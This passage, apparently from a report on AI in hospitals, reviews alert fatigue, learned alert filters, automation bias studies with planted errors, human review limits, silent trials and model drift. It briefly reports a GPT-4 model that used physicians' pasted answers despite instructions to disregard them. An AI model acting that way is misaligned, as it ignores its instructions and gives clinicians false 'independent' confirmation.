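The mute delays the second alert, so it comes one hour before the patient meets the definition of sepsis instead of five. The 9:00 alert counts as false because sepsis began more than eight hours later. If the patient had met the definition at 16:00, the second alert would have come too late, and the 9:00 alert would have counted as correct even though the physician had found no infection.

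This problem is more likely early in a hospital visit. At Tufts, 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours reached the threshold, compared with 2% to 3% later on. But 72% of sepsis cases began within the first 12 hours, so muting alerts soon after arrival covers much of the riskiest period. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alerts are common among patients who later develop sepsis, which would mean muting often silences alerts for the patients who need them most.

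The simulation may exaggerate the danger to patients. Nobody saw the alerts, so the simulation couldn't capture what a physician would do after the first one, such as watching the patient more closely. Still, it shows that a hospital can make a model's alerts much less informative without changing the model. A hospital could reduce the problem by ending the mute early when the score rises sharply. This would have produced an alert at 13:00 in the example, but it would also produce more false alerts.

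### Models that decide which alerts to show

A learned model can also filter the alerts that rules generate. Developers train it on past alerts, with facts about the patient, the drug and the clinician, labeled by whether the clinician overrode the alert. The model then estimates the chance that a clinician will override each new alert, and the software hides the alert if that chance is high enough.

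Alert overrides seem fairly predictable. According to VUMC News' *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024), a model that Siru Liu and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center trained on two years of responses to alerts accurately predicted when users would dismiss specific ones. There is less evidence about what happens to patients when a hospital uses such predictions. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) found only ten studies of AI methods for improving hospital medication alerts. Two had put their alerts into hospital practice, and none had tested its model on data from elsewhere. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that using learned models to suppress alerts has worked in single-site studies.

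Some learned systems look for prescribing errors directly instead of predicting overrides. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) presents a favorable case study of MedAware, a commercial system used at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. MedAware produced almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's old rules, and its alerts were five times more clinically relevant.

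This is a large improvement for a physician who reads the alerts, but the number of relevant alerts may have fallen. Suppose the old rules produced 10,000 alerts, of which 10% were relevant, and MedAware produced 100, of which 50% were relevant. Physicians would see 50 relevant alerts instead of 1,000. They may not be worse off, because they probably ignored most of the 1,000, and MedAware can catch errors that rules miss. At two medical centers in Boston, the existing system would not have generated 68% of MedAware's alerts. To judge the change, a hospital would need to know which relevant alerts had disappeared and what happened to the patients they concerned.

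### How past overrides can teach a model to hide useful alerts

Using a model that predicts overrides to filter alerts assumes that the alerts clinicians dismiss are useless. That is usually reasonable for allergy alerts, but it would mostly be wrong for the kidney alerts that Cho and colleagues studied. Clinicians overrode 78 of every 100 alerts, and if the reviewers' sample was representative, only about 23 of those 78 overrides were appropriate. A model that predicted every override and hid those alerts would remove about 23 that clinicians were right to dismiss and 55 that they should have followed.

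Hiding the 55 might change little at first, because clinicians were already ignoring them. But the hospital would lose the chance to rewrite or redesign the alerts so that clinicians followed them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that training on clinicians' responses may perpetuate poor decisions. Its method instead relies on evidence that the patient has tolerated the drug, which is a better indicator than an override of whether an allergy alert is false.

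In the San Francisco case, whether a learned model would have shown the warning about 39 pills depends on the model's inputs. Clinicians override most dose alerts, so a model that used only the type of alert and the physician's past responses would probably have hidden the warning. A model that also used the size of the overdose might have kept it, but only if its training data included enough extreme doses that physicians had corrected.

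When the model hides a useful alert, the mistake is as hard to notice as the missing reminders at the Brigham. Clinicians cannot respond to an alert they never see, so retraining the model only on alerts they saw will not correct the mistake. The override rate also falls because the software no longer shows the alerts that clinicians used to dismiss, and the hospital may take this as proof of success.

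When a committee removes a rule-based alert, staff know which warning is gone. A learned filter may hide a warning for one patient and show it for another. To find the filter's mistakes, the hospital would have to record every hidden alert and what happened to the patient. It could also show a small random share of the alerts the filter would otherwise hide, to see whether clinicians act on them.

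The Vanderbilt team instead used its model to suggest improvements to the alerts. It planned an interface for experts to evaluate these suggestions, so a person could still read and test each change to a rule. The explanations also revealed cases in which users dismissed alerts because of what Liu and colleagues called "downstream issues beyond the alerts themselves" (Medical Xpress, 2024).

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a similar problem with an alert about checking a new patient's home medications. The alert appeared when physicians started the process before pharmacists had finished their part. A model trained on overrides could have learned to hide the alert, but physicians would still have started too early.

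## Automation bias: why clinicians accept wrong advice

The nurse in the San Francisco overdose trusted the barcode scanner's wrong confirmation. This was automation bias, which means giving automated advice too much weight. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into two kinds of error. In a commission error, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, a clinician fails to act because the software did not prompt them to.

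A physician makes a commission error by giving antibiotics to a young woman with abdominal pain because a language model suggested a stomach infection. It is an omission error if the physician would normally have ordered a pregnancy test but doesn't because the model left it out. Commission errors are easier to study, because researchers can plant wrong advice and count how many clinicians follow it. Omission errors may matter more, since most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark were omissions.

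### Why clinicians rely on wrong advice

Checking advice takes effort. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review of automation in aviation, medicine and the military, in which Parasuraman and Manzey traced automation bias to how people divide their attention. People were especially likely to skip independent checks when they had a lot else to think about. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 participants reviewed an AI system's suggested labels and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work.

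Automation bias is hard to avoid in medicine because hospitals often introduce these tools to save time. Suppose a physician needs ten minutes to work through a difficult case and one minute to read a language model's answer. Accepting the answer saves nine minutes, but also working through the case saves none. AHRQ, the US agency that runs PSNet, warns that clinicians may review AI output less carefully to get the promised benefit.

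Clinicians may also accept wrong advice because they feel that they share responsibility with the software. The registry entry for *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial in Pakistan by Lahore University of Management Sciences, lists this and saved effort as possible causes, but the trial did not test them separately. Fluent, confident prose may also contribute by making an answer seem more reliable than it is. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

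A system's good record can also make people less careful. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, so experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the good record.

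### How the same clinician can ignore alerts and trust advice

One habit that can explain both ignored alerts and misplaced trust is choosing the easier option. A physician can dismiss most alerts with a click, but acting on one may mean changing an order or examining the patient. When the system writes a treatment plan, accepting it is usually easier, because rejecting it means writing another.

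The other habit is judging advice by how often its source is right. At Michigan, about 13% of the patients whom Epic's second sepsis model flagged had sepsis, so a physician who dismissed every alert would be correct in about 87% of cases. If a language model gave good advice in 95% of cases, a physician who accepted all of it would be right 95% of the time. Both physicians would usually be right without assessing any patients, but the first would miss every flagged patient who had sepsis, and the second would accept all of the model's bad advice.

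General distrust of AI gives little protection against wrong advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI system. Radiologists rated the AI-labeled advice as lower in quality. Yet inaccurate advice made physicians less accurate, and many radiologists followed it repeatedly, according to *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. That pilot study had a similar result. Its participants, mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less on average but accepted half of them.

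Some specialists are harder to mislead. The same article cites a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which dermatologists classifying images relied little on AI overall, but more when it was correct. Automation bias therefore seems to depend on the task and on how well clinicians could do it alone.

### Explanations

Regulators and researchers hoped that explanations would help clinicians recognize a faulty model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this before language models were common in clinics. In the study, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

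Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated any patient aged 80 or older as likely to have pneumonia. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. For the biased model, the maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

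| Change from 73% accuracy without AI | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heat maps improved results by only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even the upper end of that interval would not have made up for the 11-point loss. Clinicians should have been able to tell from a highlighted rib cage that the model was not relying on the lungs, but they had to know how to read the map and then trust their reading over the prediction.

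### Citations

A citation should be more useful than a heat map, because a physician can read the source and compare it with the advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, they saw the answer from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines and a textbook, and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

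Physicians' accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. Of their 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the question.

When physicians and CORA disagreed, the physicians' view of the citations made a large difference.

| | Physician thought a citation supported CORA | Physician thought no citation did |
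|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians usually resisted a wrong answer when its citations looked irrelevant, but usually accepted it when a citation seemed to support it. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. Such a citation may be more dangerous than none because it makes the answer look verifiable.

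There were few wrong answers, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference. An experiment that paired the same wrong answer with different citations could test this.

### Training, warnings and confidence signals

Hospitals could also train clinicians to recognize a language model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers.

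The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary medical sources. Half could see the original recommendations, and the others could see versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three cases. The errors were subtle, but the researchers intended trained doctors to be able to spot them. Three physicians who did not know each participant's group graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

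Physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the others. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 23 points on average. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

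The trial shows that 20 hours of training does not make physicians immune to automation bias. Training may still reduce it, but the trial can't show whether it does because every participant was trained. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have done alone.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026) tested reminders shown next to AI advice. The trial randomized 72 physicians with AI training into two groups. Both groups judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a colored signal for each case, and it scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

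According to the registry entry that Lahore University of Management Sciences filed for the trial, three language models each rate their confidence in the advice, and the software averages the ratings to set the signal's color. Red means the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange means it is above that but below 100%, and green means all three ratings are 100%. A physician can therefore spend more time on the red cases and less on the others, which addresses limited attention better than a general warning to be careful.

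The planted errors probably made the signal look more effective than it would be in practice, because a language model had a good chance of detecting that the advice had been altered. GPT-5.1, which supplied the original advice, was also one of the three models, and it may be confident in its own natural mistakes. If the other two make the same mistake, the physician sees a green signal beside wrong advice and has even less reason to check it. The trial also tested the accuracy figure and the colors together, so either could account for most of the benefit.

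Simple warnings may also have some effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced a biased AI system's influence on people's decisions, but the task was a simulation with invented diseases.

### Whether the physician or the software should go first

Another remedy is to have physicians write down a diagnosis before they see the software's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse among 70 US physicians using a customized GPT-4. In both groups, the software could put the physician's and the model's diagnoses in one table, with points of disagreement and comments on each.

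| Who diagnosed the case | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician with ordinary sources | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians scored higher with AI than with ordinary sources, whether they answered before or after seeing its advice. Answering first did not help them overall, and they scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when they saw the AI's advice first. This may be because the AI was usually right. The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial provides little evidence about which order better protects physicians from wrong advice. Among physicians who answered first, seeing the AI's advice raised the score for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

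The trial also found that the AI's opinion was not always independent of the physician's. When physicians went first, they pasted their answers into the software along with the case, and the model sometimes used these answers despite instructions to disregard them while forming its own opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first and 3% when the AI did. A physician who reads such a list may take it for independent confirmation. Software could avoid this by hiding the physician's answer from the model until the model has finished its own.

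### Whether clinicians learn from outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) used two online experiments with 223 physicians to test whether clinicians lose trust in software after seeing it fail. Each physician saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, and the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

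| | Effective drug (105 physicians) | Useless drug (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who received it | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who received it | 56% | 37% |
| Physicians' rating of the drug for "highly sensitive" patients | 70 out of 100 | 68 out of 100 |
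| Physicians' rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 out of 100 | 47 out of 100 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

Because physicians followed the labels, they saw less evidence that the labels were wrong. In the experiment with the effective drug, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left about three untreated for comparison. They could see that most treated patients recovered, but had little chance to learn how many would have recovered without the drug.

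The AI labels explain only part of the drug's ratings. Physicians rated the useless drug at 47 even for patients whom the AI had called less sensitive, and people often credit a treatment when most patients get better without it. The labels account for the gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients. In practice, physicians also know far more about their patients than they did in the experiment, and the instructions did not mention whether anyone had tested the system. But real outcomes often arrive days later and may reach a different physician, so learning from them could be harder than it was in the experiment.

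### Skill loss

Clinicians can catch wrong advice only if they could have found the right answer themselves. They may lose some of this ability if they use software for long enough. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers. The centers introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and switched it on only on certain days. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the tool's introduction. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterward. After adjustment for age and sex, the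 odds of finding one were 31% lower.

The researchers acknowledge that their design is open to bias. They had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter, such as workload, could have caused the decline. The study counted 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 1,382 afterward, including those done with AI, so the endoscopists may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is also a short time for endoscopists averaging almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention on days without the tool, which would still be a problem but might be easier to reverse.

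A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline among 13 Norwegian endoscopists, who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of an AI tool. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after. Less experienced endoscopists found one in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after, but the before and after rates did not differ significantly once adjusted. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another study of AI-assisted colonoscopy "a reassuring signal".

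The Norwegian result doesn't disprove the Polish one. For experienced endoscopists, it is compatible with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher odds. The AI did not improve their results while they used it, so they may never have relied on it much. Together, the studies leave skill loss possible but unproven, even for colonoscopy. They provide little evidence about physicians who use language models for diagnosis, which is a different skill.

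### What planted errors can and can't measure

The experiments show that clinicians often follow wrong advice, but not how often this harms patients. That depends on how often the advice is wrong, how often clinicians follow wrong advice, and how often following it causes harm. Because researchers planted the errors, the experiments measure only the second of these. Suppose clinicians follow half of all wrong advice and a tenth of those mistakes cause harm. Software that is wrong in 20% of cases would then harm 10 patients in 1,000, while software that is wrong in 4% would harm two.

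Clinicians may also follow a different share of wrong advice in a real clinic. Physicians in the trial in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case and knew that someone would grade their work, so they may have been more careful than usual. They also saw an error in every second case. Real errors are rarer, and AHRQ warns that people monitor a reliable system less closely. But a physician in a clinic can examine the patient, ask a colleague or change the plan if the patient gets worse.

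Automation bias was less common in an experiment in which medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that AI advice turned a right judgment into a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (7%) and a wrong judgment into a right one in 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

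Critics who focus on automation bias can also overlook the harm from rejecting good advice. A physician who wrongly dismisses a sepsis alert may delay antibiotics that the patient needs. In the dermatology study, physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which CORA was wrong. They failed to adopt CORA's right answer in 61 of the 171 cases in which they were wrong. Rejecting good advice left more than three times as many wrong answers as accepting bad advice did. These counts don't reflect how serious each mistake would have been for a patient.

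Telling clinicians to trust software less would lead them to accept less wrong advice but reject more correct advice. They need a better way to recognize wrong advice. Medical knowledge seems to help with both errors. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports an experiment on ear infections in which wrong advice misled medical students more than experienced physicians. Students were also more likely to keep a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right.

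### When a physician adds something to the software

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a physician working alone is right in 80 and the software is right in 88. To improve on the software, a physician who reviews its advice has to correct more of its 12 wrong answers than the number of right answers they replace with wrong ones.

| | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both right | 73 |
| Only the software right | 15 |
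| Only the physician right | 7 |
| Both wrong | 5 |

If the physician keeps any answer on which the two agree, the result depends on the 22 cases where only one of them is right.

| Physician | Accepts the software's right answer | Keeps own right answer | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each case carefully | 12 of 15 | 6 of 7 | 91 |
| Accepts all advice | 15 of 15 | 0 of 7 | 88 |
| Rejects most advice | 3 of 15 | 7 of 7 | 83 |

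The careful physician and the software together do better than either alone. The physician who accepts everything only matches the software, and the one who rejects most advice does better than when working alone but worse than the software. To beat the software, a physician has to reject more wrong answers than right ones. The careful physician does this, rejecting six wrong answers and three right ones.

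Physicians in the dermatology study rejected 31 of CORA's wrong answers and 61 of its right ones. According to the study's counts, CORA alone would have been right about 87% of the time, while physicians with CORA were right 83% of the time. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and CORA's, they would have reached 94%. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three GPT-4 trials with similar results, two by Goh and colleagues and one by Everett and colleagues. Physicians with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in any of them.

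As the software gets more accurate, physicians have a harder time improving on its advice. Suppose a newer version is right in 97 of the 100 cases, and the physician is right in two of the three that it gets wrong. A physician who overrode it only in those two cases would add two right answers, but one who also rejected three correct recommendations would do worse than the software alone.

This doesn't mean hospitals should remove the physician. The two cases might involve fatal mistakes and the three only minor ones. Researchers also give the physician and the model the same written facts, while in a clinic the physician may notice that a patient looks much sicker than the record suggests. Developers can also try to make the physician and the model complement each other. Everett and colleagues describe a method that trains a model to be most accurate on the cases that pathologists find hardest.

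### What a human in the loop can guarantee

Hospitals and vendors often describe a clinician who reviews each recommendation as "a human in the loop". This arrangement can guarantee that the software does not treat anyone on its own and that someone with the authority to stop a bad recommendation has the chance to do so. The clinician can also bring in facts that the software doesn't have. US device law takes into account whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, but clinicians who can review it may still do so poorly.

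Human review can't guarantee that wrong advice will be caught. It is weakest when the advice leaves something out, when a citation appears to support a mistake, and when the error is a pattern across many patients. A physician who sees one 80-year-old with a high pneumonia score can't know that the model gives every 80-year-old a high score. Asking several people to review the advice may not help much if each assumes another has checked it.

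A hospital can measure how well its clinicians catch errors. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. A hospital could do this for a sample of patients, since doing it for every patient would take too long.

The results would show how accurate the software itself has to be. If a hospital will tolerate one severe error per 1,000 patients and its clinicians catch 60% of the software's severe errors, the software can make at most 2.5 per 1,000. The hospital would have to repeat the measurement after each major update, because clinicians may check a more accurate version less carefully.

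## How hospitals test and monitor learned models

Clinicians have to catch more errors when the software is less accurate with their own patients, and the vendor's figures may not show how accurate it is with those patients. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, was much more accurate in some hospitals than in others. A hospital therefore has to do some testing itself, starting before anyone sees an alert.

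| Step | Data | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Every model's version, vendor, purpose and owner | A coordinator, and department heads who report what they use |
| Silent trial | Live scores, saved but hidden from clinicians | Analysts who connect the model to the record |
| Local validation | Outcomes for all patients with a saved score, including those with low scores | A statistician, and clinicians who review charts |
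| Choice of threshold | Alerts per day and missed cases at each threshold | The nurses or physicians who will answer the alerts |
| Staged launch | Response times, treatments and complaints in the first units | A trainer and a clinical lead in each unit |
| Monitoring | Inputs, alert counts, and outcomes as they become known | Analysts and the model's owner |
| Retraining or switching off | A new set of patients with known outcomes | Someone with the authority to stop the model |

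### Inventory and silent trial

Many models arrive as part of the record software, so a hospital may not have a full list of the ones it runs. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 80% of US hospitals with predictive models got at least some of them from their record vendor. In *AI Governance*, the nonprofit Institute for Healthcare Improvement recommends an inventory of models, along with clear rules about who controls each one and what happens when it performs poorly. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, wants hospitals to define who is accountable for a tool's risks for as long as they use it. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals made several people or groups accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Sharing accountability could provide extra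 checks, but it could also lead each group to assume that another has done the work.

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the model on current patients and hides the results from the clinicians treating those patients. The trial shows whether the data reach the model in time, how often values are missing and how many alerts staff would get, according to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*. Nobody acts on the scores, so they can't change what happens to the patients.

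*The silent trial* describes a silent trial of a model that reads kidney ultrasounds of infants and predicts which of them will need surgery for a blockage. From August to December 2020, clinicians treated patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions and later checked who had surgery. The review *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery* reports that the model's AUROC fell from 0.90 during development to 0.50 in the trial, no better than guessing. Without the trial, the hospital could have started using this model to advise families. The developers fixed the problems they found, and the model then reached AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.91 on two silent datasets.

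A review of silent trials found that their methods and measures varied widely and that they lacked clear guidelines (Adelaide University, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, 2026). A hospital that says it has done a silent trial may therefore have checked only that the software runs.

### Local validation of a vendor's model for children

Local validation means measuring a model's accuracy on the hospital's own patients. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) did this in two emergency departments of a large children's health system. When a child's score crossed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse, and the team met for a "sepsis huddle". The study's measure of accuracy took into account the threshold and when alerts appeared in practice, and by this measure the model was substantially less accurate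 than the vendor had reported. The researchers suggest that a vendor's figures may not hold elsewhere because patients, workflows and documentation habits differ between hospitals.

Sepsis was also rare, with 1,114 cases in 331,061 visits after the launch. If a model had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, which would be excellent for sepsis, only about 5% of its alerts in these departments would be correct.

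Even so, children with sepsis received their first fluids 16.7 minutes sooner than before the launch (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 31.8). The average time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, and the 30-day death rate fell from 6.1% (45 of 741 patients) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), but both changes could be due to chance. The study compared two periods, so other changes in care may have contributed. The recorded rate of sepsis also rose, from 0.28% to 0.34% of visits. If the alerts led staff to recognize milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even without better treatment. Still, a hospital that looked only at accuracy might have rejected a model that helped its patients.

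### Sepsis Watch in community hospitals

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina has used Sepsis Watch, a neural network trained on the hospital's own patients, since 2018. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, published in final form in 2025, Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested the model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community hospital system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, and the model was about as accurate for Black patients as for white patients. This is good evidence that a model can work in a new hospital system without local retraining.

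The study is weaker evidence that the model would help patients there, because it used records from 2020 and 2021 and nobody saw the alerts. Many of the researchers worked at Duke. The study's definition of sepsis required an order for a blood culture, so it left out cases that clinicians had missed. Including many emergency patients who were not very ill probably also raised the AUROC.

The model had its best AUROC, 0.96, at a small standalone emergency department, but its alerts would have been more useful at the largest department, where the AUROC was 0.92. Only 1% of visits to the small department involved sepsis, compared with almost 4% at the largest. With thresholds set so that one in five alerts was correct, the model caught 27% of cases at the small department and 76% at the largest.

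### Choosing a threshold and launching in stages

Summa's largest emergency department had about six cases of sepsis a day. After each alert about a patient, the simulation silenced further alerts about that patient for eight hours.

| Threshold | Alerts per day | Correct alerts | Cases caught | Cases missed per day | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 34 | 16% | 92% | 0.5 | 4.6 hours |
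| 0.6 | 29 | 20% | 84% | 1.0 | 4.2 hours |
| 0.8 | 25 | 21% | 73% | 1.7 | 4.0 hours |
| 0.9 | 14 | 26% | 55% | 2.9 | 3.9 hours |

Raising the threshold avoids about six to ten alerts for each additional case the model misses. If each alert takes a nurse 15 minutes, alerts take up eight and a half hours of nursing time a day at the lowest threshold in the table and three and a half at the highest. Statisticians can't tell from these figures whether the emergency department has a nurse available, so Valan and colleagues recommend settling the threshold after a silent trial in which front-line clinicians check whether the flagged patients deserve a review.

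When the model misses a case at this stage, it only means that no warning was given, and clinicians may still recognize the sepsis themselves. A hospital could learn more by also counting how many of the cases caught at each threshold were treated late.

Hospitals can then switch on the alerts in one unit before the others. At Duke, a team from several professions designed the workflow for Sepsis Watch in 2016, two years before the model went into use. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management in the Intensive Care Unit* reports that in a six-month pilot the system worked 99.3% of the time and identified about seven high-risk patients a day, in addition to 14 who already met the criteria for sepsis. IHI recommends that hospitals agree in advance on explicit go/no-go thresholds, the results required to go ahead. Otherwise, staff who have spent two years on a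 project may find reasons to accept almost any result.

### Drift

A model can pass all these tests and still drift later. Changed codes can cause this, and so can changes in medical practice or in the patients themselves, as happened when the coronavirus arrived. For example, a sepsis model may learn to treat a lactate test as a sign of danger because physicians order it when they are worried. If the hospital then starts testing everyone on arrival, the model will give higher scores to patients who are no sicker than before.

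The University of Michigan paused alerts from Epic's first sepsis model in April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, because nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that drift may have made the model less accurate, or that the alerts may have been accurate but more than staff could handle, since over a quarter of patients hospitalized in the first wave went to intensive care or died. Retraining might correct drift but not an excess of accurate alerts, and the hospital could tell which problem it had only by checking patients' outcomes.

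### Why success can look like failure

Outcome data can also be misleading once clinicians act on the alerts. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents the event, the record shows an alert followed by no event, which looks like a false alarm.

Suppose a model predicts which ward patients will need an emergency transfer to intensive care, and generates an alert when the predicted risk is above 20%. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have a risk of 40% and the other 900 a risk of 1%. During the silent trial, 40 of the 100 high-risk patients need a transfer. The hospital then starts showing the alerts to staff, and in a similar group of patients, earlier treatment prevents 30 of the 40 expected transfers.

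| | Silent trial | Alerts shown | After retraining on the second column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients above the threshold | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Transfers among the 100 high-risk patients | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Transfers among the other 900 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 10% | No alerts |
| Sensitivity | 82% | 53% | 0% |

The model is the same in the first two columns, and its alerts prevented 30 transfers. But its measured accuracy fell sharply, and an analyst could easily conclude that it has drifted. If the hospital retrains the model on the new record, in which only 10% of these patients needed a transfer, similar patients will score below the alert threshold. The alerts will then stop, and the 30 transfers will no longer be prevented.

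10% is an accurate estimate of the risk for patients who get an alert, but the hospital needs to know the risk without an alert to decide whether to show one. A real model would usually weaken more gradually than this one, because treatment prevents fewer events and hospitals may combine old and new records when they retrain.

The bias can also go the other way, since a sepsis alert can prompt orders that make the alert look correct. A hospital therefore can't apply a standard correction without knowing how its alerts affect both patients and the label.

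One remedy is to withhold a random sample of alerts, such as one in ten, so the hospital can compare similar patients with and without an alert. In the example, 40% of high-risk patients whose alerts were hidden would need a transfer, compared with 10% of those whose alerts were shown. This would show that the model still works and that the alerts help. The patients with hidden alerts would also provide retraining data unaffected by the alerts.

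Hiding about 30 alerts would usually be enough to distinguish a rate of 40% from one of 10%, but it would allow nine transfers that an alert would have prevented. To estimate the 40% to within 10 percentage points, the hospital would have to hide about 92 alerts, which would allow about 28 such transfers. The patients transferred would be worse off so that the hospital could protect later ones.

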